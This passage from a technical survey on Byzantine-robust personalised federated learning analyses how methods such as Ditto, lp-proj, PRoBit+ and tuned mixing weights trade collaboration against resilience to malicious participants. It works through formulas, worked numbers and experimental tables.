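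The same holds with more parameters. If agent $i$'s loss curves upwards at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature $\mu$, moving the shared model by some distance moves the personal model by at most $\rho/(\mu+\rho)$ times that distance. This bound guarantees protection against arbitrary messages only if something else limits how far they can move the shared model, which the plain average in Ditto's basic version does not do.

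### The best pull strength on linear problems

Ditto's theory of attacks avoids this difficulty by assuming a mild kind of attacker. Each of the $n$ agents estimates a number from $m$ samples with noise variance $\sigma^2$. The honest agents' true values come from a normal distribution with variance $\tau^2$. The $f$ malicious agents have values drawn from a normal distribution with the same centre and a larger variance $\tau_a^2$, and they follow the algorithm otherwise. For an honest agent, the pull strength with the lowest expected squared error is then

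$$\rho^* = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\cdot\frac{n}{n\tau^2 + \frac{f}{n-1}(\tau_a^2-\tau^2)}.$$

The best pull is therefore weaker when agents have more samples, when their true values differ more, and when there are more attackers or more extreme ones. Without attackers, the formula reduces to $\sigma^2/(m\tau^2)$, the variance of an agent's own estimate divided by the variance between agents. Li and colleagues extend the result to linear regression when each agent's inputs vary equally in all directions, and by the same amount for every agent.

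To see the sizes involved, take 100 agents with ten samples each, $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\tau^2 = 1$. Local training then has an expected squared error of 1. The formulas give the following errors for Ditto:

| Malicious agents | Best ρ | Error at best ρ | Error at ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 10, with variance 101 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 10, with variance 10,001 | 0.09 | 0.92 | 3.0 |

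Ten attackers who are typically off by 10 move the average by only about 0.3 here, because they err in random directions and largely cancel out. If all ten agreed to err in the same direction, they would move it by 1, but the theorem does not cover that case. In the last row, the pull is wrong for the attack, and an agent that keeps $\rho = 1$ does three times as badly as it would alone.

Li and colleagues also prove that no algorithm beats Ditto with the best $\rho$ in this model when there are no attackers. With attackers, the claim is only that Ditto makes the best use of two numbers, the agent's own estimate and the plain average of the others. A server that looks at individual reports can do better. In the last row, the attackers are typically 100 away from everyone else, so discarding the obvious outliers would bring the error back to about 0.51.

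The same $\rho^*$ also minimises the variance of the honest agents' errors, and in this formal sense Ditto reconciles fairness with robustness. However, this result also applies to agents drawn from a single bell curve. Even then, with no attackers and $\rho = 1$, an honest agent whose true value lies three standard deviations from the centre has an expected error of about 2.5, compared with 1 for local training. About one agent in twelve lies far enough out to lose by collaborating at that setting. Such an agent should use a smaller $\rho$, if it can tell from its few samples that it is unusual.

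This falls far short of resilience to arbitrary messages. A 2024 paper by Allouah and colleagues groups Ditto with other work that offers only a "limited theoretical analysis" of the general case.

### What the early experiments found

The experiments covered much more than the theory. Li and colleagues tested five main datasets with 23 to 515 agents, including handwritten characters divided by writer (FEMNIST), photographs of celebrities and questions from a programming forum. In the three attacks they used, malicious agents trained on flipped or random labels, sent random parameters, or scaled up their updates to dominate the average (model replacement).

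The following accuracies, in per cent, are averages over honest agents. Ditto's server used the plain average.

| Data and attack | Malicious share | Shared model | Local training | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, no attack | 0% | 80.4 | 62.8 | 83.4 |
| Characters, random labels | 50% | 72.7 | 62.7 | 76.2 |
| Characters, model replacement | 10% | 51.7 | 62.2 | 68.5 |
| Characters, model replacement | 20% | 31.4 | 62.0 | 61.3 |
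| Clothing, model replacement | 20% | 55.1 | 87.4 | 90.2 |
| Clothing, model replacement | 50% | 27.5 | 87.6 | 87.3 |

(In a different table, the paper also gives 36.4 for the shared model in the fourth row.) Averaged over all datasets and attacks, Ditto beat the strongest robust defence for a shared model by about 6 points. Compared with local training, Ditto gained a lot under mild attacks but nothing under the strongest ones.

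Ditto did better when the server also capped the size of updates. With the cap, it reached 81.3% accuracy on the characters under model replacement by 10% of agents, and 67.2% with 20%. The personal models were still useful at 20%, even though the accuracy of the capped shared model on its own fell to 6.1%.

Each agent chose its own $\rho$ for the accuracies in the table, using held-out data where it had enough. Li and colleagues assumed that the agents know whether the attack is strong and gave them a lower range of values if it was, which helped them considerably in choosing $\rho$. The attacks were also fairly crude by later standards. None used small coordinated shifts like ALIE's, and the paper left backdoors to future work.

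Lin, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Federated Learning towards Communication Efficiency, Robustness and Fairness*, later showed the weakness of the plain average. They tested Ditto against malicious agents that flipped the signs of their messages and rescaled them at random. On an image dataset, Ditto stopped working once more than 20% of agents were malicious.

### Capping the pull on each agent

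Lin and colleagues proposed lp-proj, which changes the penalty in two ways. All agents receive the same random matrix $P$, fixed at the start, which turns a model with $d$ parameters into a much shorter list of $d_{\mathrm{sub}}$ numbers. The agents share only this short list $\tilde w$, and agent $i$ minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i) + \frac{\rho}{p}\,\|\tilde w - P\theta_i\|_p^p.$$

The penalty does not measure differences between models in directions that $P$ maps to zero, so attackers cannot use it to move a personal model in those directions. Honest agents cannot use it to help each other in those directions either. When $d_{\mathrm{sub}} = 0$, the method is local training.

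The choice of $p$ matters more for resilience. With $p = 2$, the penalty is a squared distance, so its pull grows with the distance, as in Ditto. With $p = 1$, the penalty is a sum of absolute differences, so its pull along each shared coordinate never exceeds $\rho$. In the example with an estimate of 2 and $\rho = 0.25$, the personal model stays between 1.75 and 2.25 wherever the attackers put the shared value.

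For strongly convex losses, this guarantees that if the rows of $P$ are orthonormal, the exact minimiser lies within $\rho\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{sub}}}/\mu$ of the locally trained model, however many agents are malicious. The bound loosens as the number of shared coordinates grows. It also limits how much honest agents can help, so an agent whose local model is badly wrong can't move further than this towards a good shared one.

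Lin and colleagues prove convergence only for the other version, with $p = 2$ and no attackers. The convergence is to a neighbourhood of a point where the gradient of the shared objective is zero. They assume smooth losses, a limited spread of gradients and a sufficiently large $\rho$. They also assume that the loss depends only on the part of the model that lies in the shared subspace. The part outside the subspace then has no effect on the loss, so the theorem cannot show that leaving it free helps to personalise the model.

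They analyse attacks on linear regression with a single round of communication and three specified types of message. In one of these, the same-value attack, a malicious agent sends a list that repeats one random number. If heterogeneity is equal in all directions, lp-proj with $p=2$ has a loss no higher than Ditto's exactly when $\rho$ is above a threshold that depends on the noise, the heterogeneity and the attack. At that threshold, Ditto's loss equals that of local training. Above it, collaboration does more harm than good, and lp-proj has a lower loss than Ditto because it collaborates in fewer directions, but local training has a lower loss than either. In the paper's plotted example, local training has an expected loss of 0.75, and all the curves stay within about half a per cent of that.

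The experiments support the cap more directly. When more than 20% of agents used sign flipping, lp-proj with $p=1$ kept working, but lp-proj with $p=2$ and Ditto failed. At 80%, only lp-proj with $p=1$ and RSA, an older method that also penalises absolute differences, still reached the desired accuracy. *On ADMM in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024) later introduced a different training procedure for the squared version, again with a plain average at the server.

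### Protecting the shared model at the server

The alternative is to keep the squared penalty and limit attackers' influence on the shared model. Kundu, Wynter and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness and Personalization in Federated Learning*, had already combined personal penalties with robust aggregation in the Fed+ family of methods. They prove convergence for convex and non-convex losses under several aggregation rules, with no limit on heterogeneity. But convergence alone does not bound how far attackers can shift the result.

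*Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Personalized Federated Learning* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule based on the Huber function, which is quadratic for small distances and linear for large ones. The server chooses the value that minimises the total Huber distance to the inputs, so nearby inputs count as they would in an average, while the influence of distant inputs is capped. During training, the server adapts the distance at which the function becomes linear.

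When the honest agents report 1, 2, 3 and 6 and the threshold is fixed at 3, the Huber rule gives 3.75 if the fifth agent reports 1,000 and 2 if it reports −1,000. The trimmed mean gave 3.67 and 2, so the two rules offer similar protection here. But unlike the trimmed mean, the Huber rule doesn't discard the honest 6 in the second case, and that report still pulls the result upwards with the maximum force of 3.

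Zhang and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges for non-convex losses when the parameters must stay within a given set. Agents communicate at random intervals and can take several local steps in between. Attacks, this random communication and gradient noise all contribute to the error in the guarantee.

### One-bit messages and privacy

PRoBit+, from Lan, Xiao and Zhang (2025), in *One-Bit Model Aggregation for Differentially Private and Byzantine-Robust Personalized Federated Learning*, limits the messages themselves. Each agent trains its personal model under the squared penalty and computes how far every parameter has moved from the shared model. It then sends one random bit per parameter. If the difference is $\delta$ and $b$ is a fixed limit with $|\delta| \le b$, the agent sends

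$$+1 \text{ with probability } \frac{b+\delta}{2b}, \qquad -1 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The server averages the bits and multiplies the result by $b$. With $b = 0.01$ and a difference of 0.005, an agent sends $+1$ three times out of four, and over many agents the scaled average is about 0.005. A malicious agent can also send only $+1$ or $-1$. Lan and colleagues prove that a share $f/n$ of malicious agents shifts the expected result by at most $2(f/n)b$ per parameter. With 10 malicious agents among 100 and the same $b$, the shift is at most 0.002.

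This limit applies to a single round, and attackers can push in the same direction every round. Progress on a parameter can stall once the honest agents' average difference falls to 0.0011, because ten coordinated attackers then cancel out the 90 honest ones. The limit for the whole model grows with the square root of the number of parameters.

The random bits provide differential privacy, which limits how much the messages can reveal about any single data record. Under $(\varepsilon,0)$-differential privacy, changing one record changes the probability of any message by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$. If one record can change an agent's update by at most $\Delta_1$ in total, PRoBit+ achieves this in each round when

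$$b \ge \max|\delta| + \Big(1+\frac1\varepsilon\Big)\Delta_1,$$

where the maximum runs over all agents. Privacy losses accumulate over rounds. Simple addition gives a total $\varepsilon$ of 30 for the 300 rounds in the experiments at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, although more careful accounting would give less.

Stronger privacy requires a larger $b$, and the attackers' maximum shift rises in proportion to $b$. In the paper's setting, lowering $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the last term of the condition from 0.0022 to 0.0202.

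Lan and colleagues also bound the average squared gradient of the shared objective during training. They assume that losses are smooth with bounded slopes and that, except close to a stationary point, the honest agents' mean squared gradient is at most a constant times the squared gradient of their average. The error from one-bit messages and privacy shrinks as more agents take part, but the error from attackers does not shrink with more agents or more rounds. The bound covers the shared model, which is also the algorithm's stated output, but not the personal models.

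In tests with 10% malicious agents, PRoBit+ did better than other one-bit methods on CIFAR-10, a harder image dataset, but the geometric median with full-precision messages beat it in all eight combinations of dataset and attack. When attackers made the updates sum to zero, PRoBit+ reached 49% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 42% on the clothing images, while the geometric median reached 64% and 76%. The geometric median needs 32 times as much communication and has no built-in privacy. Lan and colleagues did not include local training in the comparison, so these tests cannot show whether an agent gained anything by taking part.

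## Guarantees for a tuned mix of own and pooled data

A bound on the shared model gives little information about how well each agent's own model performs under attack. In their 2024 work on personalisation, Allouah and colleagues directly bound an agent's own risk when attackers may send anything. The collaboration weight $\lambda$ controls both how much an agent learns from the others and how far attackers can move its model.

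### The mixed objective and its algorithm

Agent $i$ tries to minimise the mixed objective introduced earlier,

$$\mathcal{L}_i^\lambda(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_i(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_\mathcal{H}(\theta).$$

It can compute the first part exactly. It cannot compute the second, because it doesn't know which agents belong to the honest set $\mathcal{H}$. So every agent runs a robust training procedure of its own, in which it takes the place of the server. One round for agent $i$ goes as follows:

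1. It sends its current model $\theta_i$ to all the other agents.
2. Each agent $j$ returns $g_{ij}$, the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_j$ at $\theta_i$. Malicious agents may return anything.
3. Agent $i$ computes the gradient $g_{ii}$ of its own loss.
4. It applies a robust aggregation rule $F$ to all $n$ gradients, its own included. The result $R_i$ is its estimate of the honest average gradient.
5. It takes a step of size $\eta$ along the mixed gradient:

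$$\theta_i \leftarrow \Pi_\Theta\Big(\theta_i - \eta\big((1-\lambda)\,g_{ii} + \lambda R_i\big)\Big).$$

The projection $\Pi_\Theta$ returns the model to the nearest point of an allowed set $\Theta$ if the step has left it. With $\lambda = 1$ this is ordinary robust gradient descent for a shared model. (The stubbornness parameter of the network algorithm in the next section plays the part of $1-\lambda$.)

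The procedure requires a lot of computation and communication because the other agents have to evaluate their gradients at agent $i$'s model, and these gradients can't be used to train anyone else's. With 20 agents, each round requires sending 380 gradients between agents, while a shared model needs only one from each agent. Allouah and colleagues present the algorithm as a way to study what collaboration can achieve in principle, and they leave more efficient versions to future work.

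### The best weight for estimating a mean

In the simplest case each agent estimates the mean $\mu_i$ of its own distribution from $m$ samples with variance $\sigma^2$. One exchange of messages is enough. Agent $i$ reports its sample average $\hat y_i$ and uses the estimate

$$y_i^\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\hat y_i + \lambda F(\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_n).$$

The agent's error has four parts. Its own sampling error is scaled by $1-\lambda$. The other three parts are scaled by $\lambda$: the sampling error of the honest agents' average, the distance between the agent's mean and the average of the honest agents' means, and any error the attackers cause in $F$.

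Write $s = \sigma^2/m$ for the expected squared error of local training, $D_i$ for the distance from $\mu_i$ to the average honest mean, and $\Delta^2$ for the average of $D_j^2$ over the honest agents. If $F$ has robustness coefficient $\kappa$, the bound of Allouah and colleagues can be rearranged as

$$\mathbb{E}\|y_i^\lambda-\mu_i\|^2 \le 3\Big(s - 2a\lambda + \lambda^2\big[(\kappa+1)a + D_i^2 + \kappa\Delta^2\big]\Big), \qquad a = \Big(1-\tfrac{1}{n-f}\Big)s.$$

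With many agents, $a$ is almost equal to $s$. The right-hand side is a parabola in $\lambda$. Its derivative is zero when $a = \lambda\big[(\kappa+1)a + D_i^2+\kappa\Delta^2\big]$, so the best weight is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{a}{(\kappa+1)a + D_i^2 + \kappa\Delta^2}.$$

The $a$ in the numerator is the benefit of averaging, which is larger when an agent's own estimate is noisier. In the denominator, $D_i^2$ lowers the ratio for agents whose means are far from the centre. The two terms with $\kappa$ come from the attackers, who can hide in any spread among the honest reports. Some of that spread is sampling noise, so attackers can do damage even when all honest agents have the same mean. The rest, $\Delta^2$, comes from real differences between the honest agents' means, and it lets attackers harm even an agent whose mean is exactly at the centre.

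### A case with 600 agents

The simulations of Allouah and colleagues use 600 agents by default, each with 20 samples of variance 225, so $s = 11.25$. The agents' true means have a variance of 4. For $\kappa$ they insert $f/(n-2f)$, the lowest value that any rule can have. For an average agent $D_i^2$ and $\Delta^2$ are then both about 4, and the formula reduces to

$$\lambda^* = \frac{s}{s+4}\cdot\frac{n-2f}{n-f}.$$

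The first factor, 0.74, is the best weight without attackers. Ditto's best pull strength puts the same weight on the shared value in this situation. The second factor reduces that weight to account for attackers and depends only on how many there are.

The table gives the resulting weights and the expected squared errors, averaged over the honest agents, under the worst attack that this $\kappa$ permits. Local training has an error of 11.25 in every row.

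| Malicious agents | κ | Best λ | Error at best λ | Error at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.74 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 4.6 | 7.8 |
| 150 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 5.7 | 11.6 |

With 150 malicious agents, full collaboration is slightly worse than local training, but the best mix still halves the error.

These errors leave out the factor of 3 in the bound, which matters. With the factor, the guaranteed error at 100 malicious agents is 13.8, so the theorem as stated does not show that collaboration beats local training here. The 3 comes from a convenient inequality, $(x+y+z)^2 \le 3(x^2+y^2+z^2)$, which allows for the possibility that all the errors point the same way. For an average over hundreds of honest agents that cannot happen. They all receive the same value of $F$, and their own sampling errors nearly cancel out, so one shared error cannot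 line up with all of them. The average error is then close to

$$(1-\lambda)^2 s + \lambda^2\big(\Delta^2 + \kappa(s+\Delta^2)\big),$$

which has its minimum at the same $\lambda^*$. A single agent has no such protection, because attackers who know its sampling error can push in the same direction.

The average agent's weight does not suit every agent either. With 100 malicious agents, an agent exactly at the centre should use $\lambda = 0.75$, and one whose mean lies three standard deviations away should use 0.22. If the second agent used the average agent's weight of 0.59, its expected error would be about 14.4 even if the attackers did nothing, which is worse than if it had worked alone.

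### From means to classifiers

For binary classification, Allouah and colleagues assume that the loss lies between 0 and 1, that every honest loss is smooth and strongly convex, with curvature between $\mu$ and $L$, and that the honest gradients have a spread of at most $G^2$. The bound on the spread is a milder assumption here than in the earlier results because the allowed set $\Theta$ is closed and bounded.

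The proof then adds up three costs.

The optimisation error is how far training ends from the minimum of the mixed objective. The robust estimate $R_i$ misses the honest average gradient by a squared distance of at most $\kappa G^2$. Only a share $\lambda$ of that miss enters each step, so its square is scaled by $\lambda^2$. Every step also brings the model closer to the minimum by a constant factor, which keeps the misses from piling up. After many rounds the remaining error is at most

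$$\frac{5L}{\mu^2}\,\lambda^2\kappa G^2.$$

At $\lambda = 1$, with $\kappa$ of order $f/n$, this has the same order in $f/n$ and $G^2$ as the lower bound for a shared model. Allouah and colleagues point out in their slides that if nothing else mattered, every agent should train alone.

The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's loss on the training samples and its expected loss on fresh data. With $N = n-f$ honest agents, it is at most

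$$2\beta\sqrt{\frac{(1-\lambda+\lambda/N)^2}{m} + \frac{\lambda^2}{mN}},$$

where $\beta$ grows roughly with $\sqrt d$, and $d$ is again the richness of the class of models. With 17 honest agents, full collaboration reduces the gap about as much as 17 times the data would. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the effect is that of only 3.4 times the data, because the agent's own samples still carry more than half of the weight. The bound holds for all models in the class at once, which it has to, since the attackers help to decide which model training ends at.

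The last source of error is the difference between the honest agents' average loss and agent $i$'s own expected loss. Let $\Phi_i$ be the discrepancy between agent $i$'s distribution and the honest agents' pooled distribution. Mixing in the pooled loss shifts the objective by at most $\lambda\Phi_i$. This bound is added twice in the proof, once for the trained model and once for the best possible one.

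After enough rounds, the total is

$$\mathcal{R}_i(\hat\theta_i) - \min_\theta \mathcal{R}_i(\theta) \;\le\; \frac{5L}{\mu^2}\lambda^2\kappa G^2 + 2\lambda\Phi_i + 4\beta\sqrt{\frac{(1-\lambda+\lambda/N)^2}{m} + \frac{\lambda^2}{mN}}$$

with high probability.

### When local training is best

The exact minimum over $\lambda$ has no convenient formula, so Allouah and colleagues simplify the square root. For large $N$ the last term is roughly $4\beta(1-\lambda)/\sqrt m$, and the whole bound becomes a parabola again. Setting its derivative to zero gives

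$$\lambda^* \approx \frac{2\beta/\sqrt m - \Phi_i}{5L\kappa G^2/\mu^2}.$$

They then drop constants and logarithms, replace $\kappa$ by $f/n$, and limit the result to the range from 0 to 1:

$$\lambda^* \approx \Pi_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sqrt{d/m} - \Phi_i}{(f/n)\,G^2}\right).$$

The formula returns 0 if $\Phi_i \ge \sqrt{d/m}$, and the agent should then train alone.

Suppose $d = 10$, $\Phi_i = 0.04$ and $G^2 = 1$, and the agent has 1,000 samples, so that $\sqrt{d/m} = 0.1$. The formula gives $\lambda = 1$ when 5% of agents are malicious, 0.4 when 15% are, and 0.2 when 30% are. With 10,000 samples, $\sqrt{d/m}$ falls to 0.03 and $\lambda = 0$ in all three cases.

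The threshold for joining does not depend on the number of attackers, because for small $\lambda$ the benefit of collaborating grows in proportion to $\lambda$, while the damage from attackers grows in proportion to $\lambda^2$. According to this bound, attackers therefore affect only how much an agent should collaborate. They matter much more when the agent must choose between a shared model and local training.

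If there are no attackers, the denominator is zero and the approximation gives full collaboration below the threshold and none above it. In mean estimation, by contrast, the best weight without attackers was 0.74. The results differ because heterogeneity enters the two bounds differently. In the squared error of a mean, the error from a wrong target grows with $\lambda^2$, so a little collaboration adds almost none. In the bound for classifiers, the corresponding term is $2\lambda\Phi_i$, which is linear in $\lambda$ and therefore matters even when $\lambda$ is small.

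Ye, Sun and Ling (2025), in *Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity*, also study when collaboration helps under attack, but they judge every model on the pooled data of all honest agents and reach nearly the opposite advice. They recommend collaboration when the agents' data differ a lot and each agent has few samples, because an agent alone cannot learn what the others' data look like. When the data are identical and plentiful, they consider collaboration unnecessary, since a lone agent's error goes to zero with more samples and the error caused by attackers does not. In a test with very heterogeneous images of digits and 2 malicious agents among 10, an agent that trained alone had a much larger generalisation error than the agents that worked together. These results do not contradict Allouah and colleagues, because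 an agent that only needs a model for its own data, such as a hospital that only treats its own patients, gains nothing from a model that also suits everyone else's.

### The experiments of 2024

The tests in *Fine-Tuning Personalization* all date from 2024 and mostly use one attack, sign flipping. The defence is nearest-neighbour mixing followed by the trimmed mean.

In the mean-estimation simulations, the agents' true means were spread around 10. If they had been centred on 0, reports with flipped signs would have looked like ordinary ones and the attack would have had little effect. Allouah and colleagues varied one quantity at a time and averaged the results over 20 runs.

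- When the honest means differed little, the best $\lambda$ was close to 1 and personalisation hardly helped. The formula gives 0.8 for identical means and 100 malicious agents.
- With more malicious agents, the best $\lambda$ fell. At 150 of 600, the right mix cut the error by about 50% compared with local training, and the table above implies 49%.
- With noisier samples, the best $\lambda$ rose but never reached 1.

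The best weights in the simulations followed the same trends as the formula. The close match at 150 attackers is partly luck, because sign flipping is not necessarily the worst attack.

The classification experiments used 20 agents. Allouah and colleagues used logistic regression to predict whether websites in the Phishing dataset were fraudulent, and a convolutional neural network to classify the handwritten digits of MNIST. The theorem does not cover the neural network because its training loss is not strongly convex. The agents held the classes in different proportions, and Allouah and colleagues tested each agent's model on data with that agent's proportions.

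Up to 9 of the 20 agents were malicious. With 9, full collaboration failed, with an accuracy below 50% on both datasets. This fits the theory, in which the lowest possible $\kappa$ rises from 0.21 with 3 malicious agents to 0.75 with 6 and 4.5 with 9. Reducing $\lambda$ improved accuracy substantially in these cases. On the digits, a $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 gave the best accuracy when agents had few samples and 3 or 6 of them were malicious. On Phishing, the same happened with 3 malicious agents.

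In the Phishing tests, the more local samples each agent had, the smaller the share of malicious agents above which local training beat a robust shared model.

These results support the general shape of the theory, but they are limited as evidence about personalisation. Agents differed only in how common each class was. They all used the same definition of a fraudulent website or a seven, so the tests do not cover conflicting labels like those of the two hospitals. Allouah and colleagues also define "fine-tuned" personalisation as using a $\lambda$ chosen in retrospect. The experiments therefore show that a good $\lambda$ existed, but not that an agent could find it during an attack.

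### What the formulas need to know

An agent would need $\kappa$, $f$ and its distance from the other honest agents to compute its best weight, but it knows none of these values exactly.

The worked example uses the lowest possible $\kappa$, but no proof shows that the rule in the experiments reaches it. For 100 malicious agents among 600, the lowest possible value is 0.25, while the proven coefficient for nearest-neighbour mixing with the trimmed mean is 4.6. Using the proven coefficient lowers the best $\lambda$ from 0.59 to 0.13. If the rule achieves $\kappa = 0.25$, choosing $\lambda = 0.13$ raises the worst-case average error from 4.6 to 8.6. The simulations suggest that the rule performs about that well against sign flipping, but against an unknown attack an agent can rely only on the proven coefficient.

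Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, study what happens when a rule is designed for $\hat f$ malicious agents but there are actually $f$. If $\hat f$ is too low, the error can be arbitrarily large. The trimmed mean, for example, then leaves in some false values, which can shift the average by any amount. A personal model shifts by $\lambda$ times that amount, which is still unbounded for any $\lambda$ above 0.

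If $\hat f$ is too high, the damage is limited. Chen and colleagues prove that the coefficient of a rule that tolerates $\hat f$ malicious agents is at least

$$\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f},$$

and that a suitable rule comes within a constant factor of this. Among 600 agents, a rule that prepares for 150 malicious ones when there are 50 has a coefficient of at least 0.375, compared with a floor of 0.1 for a rule that prepares for exactly 50. Excess caution also affects the choice of $\lambda$. An agent that expects 150 attackers when there are none uses 0.49 instead of 0.74, which raises its error from 3.0 to 3.9 even if the rule returns the honest average exactly. Overestimating is clearly the safer mistake.

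An agent most needs to know its own distance $D_i$, which is hard to measure. The obvious estimate of $D_i^2$ is the squared difference between the agent's sample average and the output of $F$. Without attackers, this averages about $D_i^2 + s$. In the example with 600 agents, $s$ is 11.25 and a typical $D_i^2$ is 4, so most of the estimate is noise. Attackers can distort it further by shifting the output of $F$. For classifiers, the discrepancy $\Phi_i$ is hard to measure for the same reasons, since it compares the agent's distribution with a pool that only the honest agents should define.

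The $\lambda$ that minimises an upper bound may also be a poor choice if the bound is loose. For $d = 10$, 1,000 samples and 95% confidence, the generalisation term alone is about 1.17 for local training, although the loss cannot exceed 1. The neural network in the digit test has about 4.3 million parameters, and an agent has at most 3,000 images if 20 agents share the training set. If $d$ is close to the number of parameters, the approximate formula gives $\lambda = 1$, or full collaboration, unless $G^2$ is very large, and full collaboration failed when 9 agents were malicious. The formula is better treated as a guide to the direction in which to adjust $\lambda$, not to its exact value. It implies that agents should collaborate less when data are plentiful, when the other agents are different, or when there are more attackers.

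### Choosing the weight from data

In more recent work, agents learn their weights during training. In *SP-CACW* (Kiselman and Levy, 2026), a single agent seeks the best model for itself. It assigns a separate weight $\alpha_j$ to every agent, including itself, and moves along the weighted sum of all the gradients. The weights minimise a bound on the learning agent's own training error. This bound balances the bias $b_j$, the difference between the expected gradients of agent $j$ and the learning agent, against the variance $\sigma_j^2$ of agent $j$'s gradients.

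If the biases stay constant, the best weights for a simplified version of the bound are

$$\alpha_j = \max\left(0,\; \frac{c - (1+2L\eta)\|b_j\|^2}{2L\eta\,\sigma_j^2}\right),$$

with $c$ set so that the weights add up to 1. Noisy agents count for less, and an agent whose bias exceeds a threshold counts for nothing. The agent cannot observe the biases, so it keeps a running average of the differences between the others' gradients and its own.

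This works well without attackers. In a test with seven agents whose digit labels followed three different schemes, Kiselman and Levy report 94.9% accuracy, against 92.4% for local training. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of images in 100 classes, the method reached 52.2% in the noisier of two settings, against 37.0% for local training. An older method, FedDisco, did slightly better there, with 54.0%.

Kiselman and Levy leave malicious agents to future work, and their current method is vulnerable to them. The learning agent fixes its weights for a round before it sees that round's gradients, and the method does not limit the size of a gradient. A malicious agent could send useful gradients until it receives a positive weight, then send an enormous gradient. The convergence theorem excludes this attack by assuming bounded gradients.

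*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) treats the aggregation weights as parameters, optimises them together with the model, and proves convergence in the presence of malicious agents. However, it learns one shared model, so the weights express how far an agent deserves trust in general, not how useful it is to a particular other agent. *Adaptive collaboration for online personalized distributed learning with heterogeneous clients* (2025) selects collaborators for each agent by comparing gradients. It mentions robustness to adversarial agents as a broader benefit, but the guarantees it lists concern convergence and the number of samples needed.

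Other methods keep a single $\lambda$ per agent. *Communication-Efficient Personalized Adaptation via Federated-Local Model Merging* (2026) merges a jointly trained language model with a locally trained one. On commonsense questions, nearly every agent did best at an intermediate $\lambda$. The method estimates $\lambda$ from Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data determine a model's parameters, and the estimate rises as joint training proceeds. This rise does not establish whether $\lambda$ would fall again if attackers corrupted the joint model.

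A simpler option is to try several values of $\lambda$ and keep the one that does best on held-out data. In *Decision-Focused Federated Learning Under Heterogeneous Objectives and Constraints* (2026), each agent sets aside 20% of its samples for this purpose. The candidates include 0 and 1, so the chosen mix never does worse on the held-out samples than the local or the shared model it combines. According to the paper, the choice may be noisy if the held-out set is small.

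Against attackers this option has a real advantage. They can corrupt the candidate models, but they cannot touch the samples that the agent uses to compare them. Suppose an agent compares 11 values of $\lambda$, including 0, on $m_v$ held-out samples that it has used for nothing else. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, the error rate of the chosen model exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

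$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln 440}{2m_v}}$$

with 95% probability, whatever the malicious agents send and however many there are. Since one candidate is the locally trained model, this also limits how much the agent can lose by collaborating.

The limit is loose for agents with little data. It is 35 percentage points with 100 held-out samples and 3.5 points with 10,000. This worst case overstates the risk, but the comparison is still noisy when few samples are held out. In the simulated setting with 20 samples per agent, holding out 20% leaves four samples for the comparison. Their average has a standard deviation of 7.5, while the agents' true means have a standard deviation of 2. The agent also trains without those four samples, which raises the error of its local estimate from 11.25 to about 14.

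## Guarantees for one algorithm on a network without a server

The tuned mix of own and pooled data requires every agent to request gradients from every other agent, but on a network without a server, an agent receives messages only from its neighbours. Ballotta and colleagues designed an algorithm for this setting, based on what they call a "conceptual affinity" between personalisation and resilience. Other agents can harm an agent's model because their data differ or because they are malicious, and in both cases the agent can protect it by relying on them less. A single parameter, the stubbornness $s$, might therefore serve both aims.

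*Robust P2P Personalized Learning* had already combined personalisation and resilience without a server. Its algorithm, CDPL, trains personal models across similar agents and tolerates malicious ones. Ballotta and colleagues claim that their method is simpler and needs no burdensome reformulation of the training problem.

### Distributed gradient descent personalises by accident

Distributed gradient descent (DGD) with a fixed step size brings the agents' models close together but never into full agreement. Suppose agents A, B and C are all linked and have the losses $\frac12(x-a_i)^2$, with optima $a_i$ of 2, 6 and 4. Each agent puts weight ½ on its own model and ¼ on each of the others, and the step size is ½. The common optimum is 4, but the models settle at 3.2, 4.8 and 4, so A's and B's models each end up 40% of the way from the common optimum to the agent's own optimum.

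This is a defect if the goal is a shared model, but an advantage if the goal is a separate model for each agent. Ballotta and colleagues compared DGD with exact diffusion, which does reach the common optimum, on a synthetic task with two classes. They tested each model on the agent's own data (local accuracy) and on everyone's data (global accuracy), then repeated the test with random noise of variance 2 added to every update. The table gives average accuracies in per cent.

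| Method | Global | Local | Global with noise | Local with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact diffusion | 93.4 | 93.4 | 50.6 | 50.2 |
| DGD | 87.6 | 97.4 | 67.4 | 68.6 |

DGD gave better local models and tolerated noise better than exact diffusion, whose accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Random noise is a much weaker test than an attack, but the result suggested that inexact agreement could help with both personalisation and resilience. DGD has no parameter for setting how much the agents disagree, so Ballotta and colleagues took one from a model of human opinions.

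### The Friedkin–Johnsen model

*Countering Election Sway* (2025) traces this model back to the French–DeGroot model, in which people average their neighbours' opinions until they reach a consensus. Friedkin and Johnsen added an innate opinion that each person never entirely gives up. With the same stubbornness for everyone, person $i$'s opinion changes by

$$x_i^{k+1} = s\,x_i^0 + (1-s)\sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j^k,$$

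where $x_i^0$ is the innate opinion and $W_{ij}$ is the weight that $i$ gives to $j$. At $s=0$ people only average, and at $s=1$ they never change their minds.

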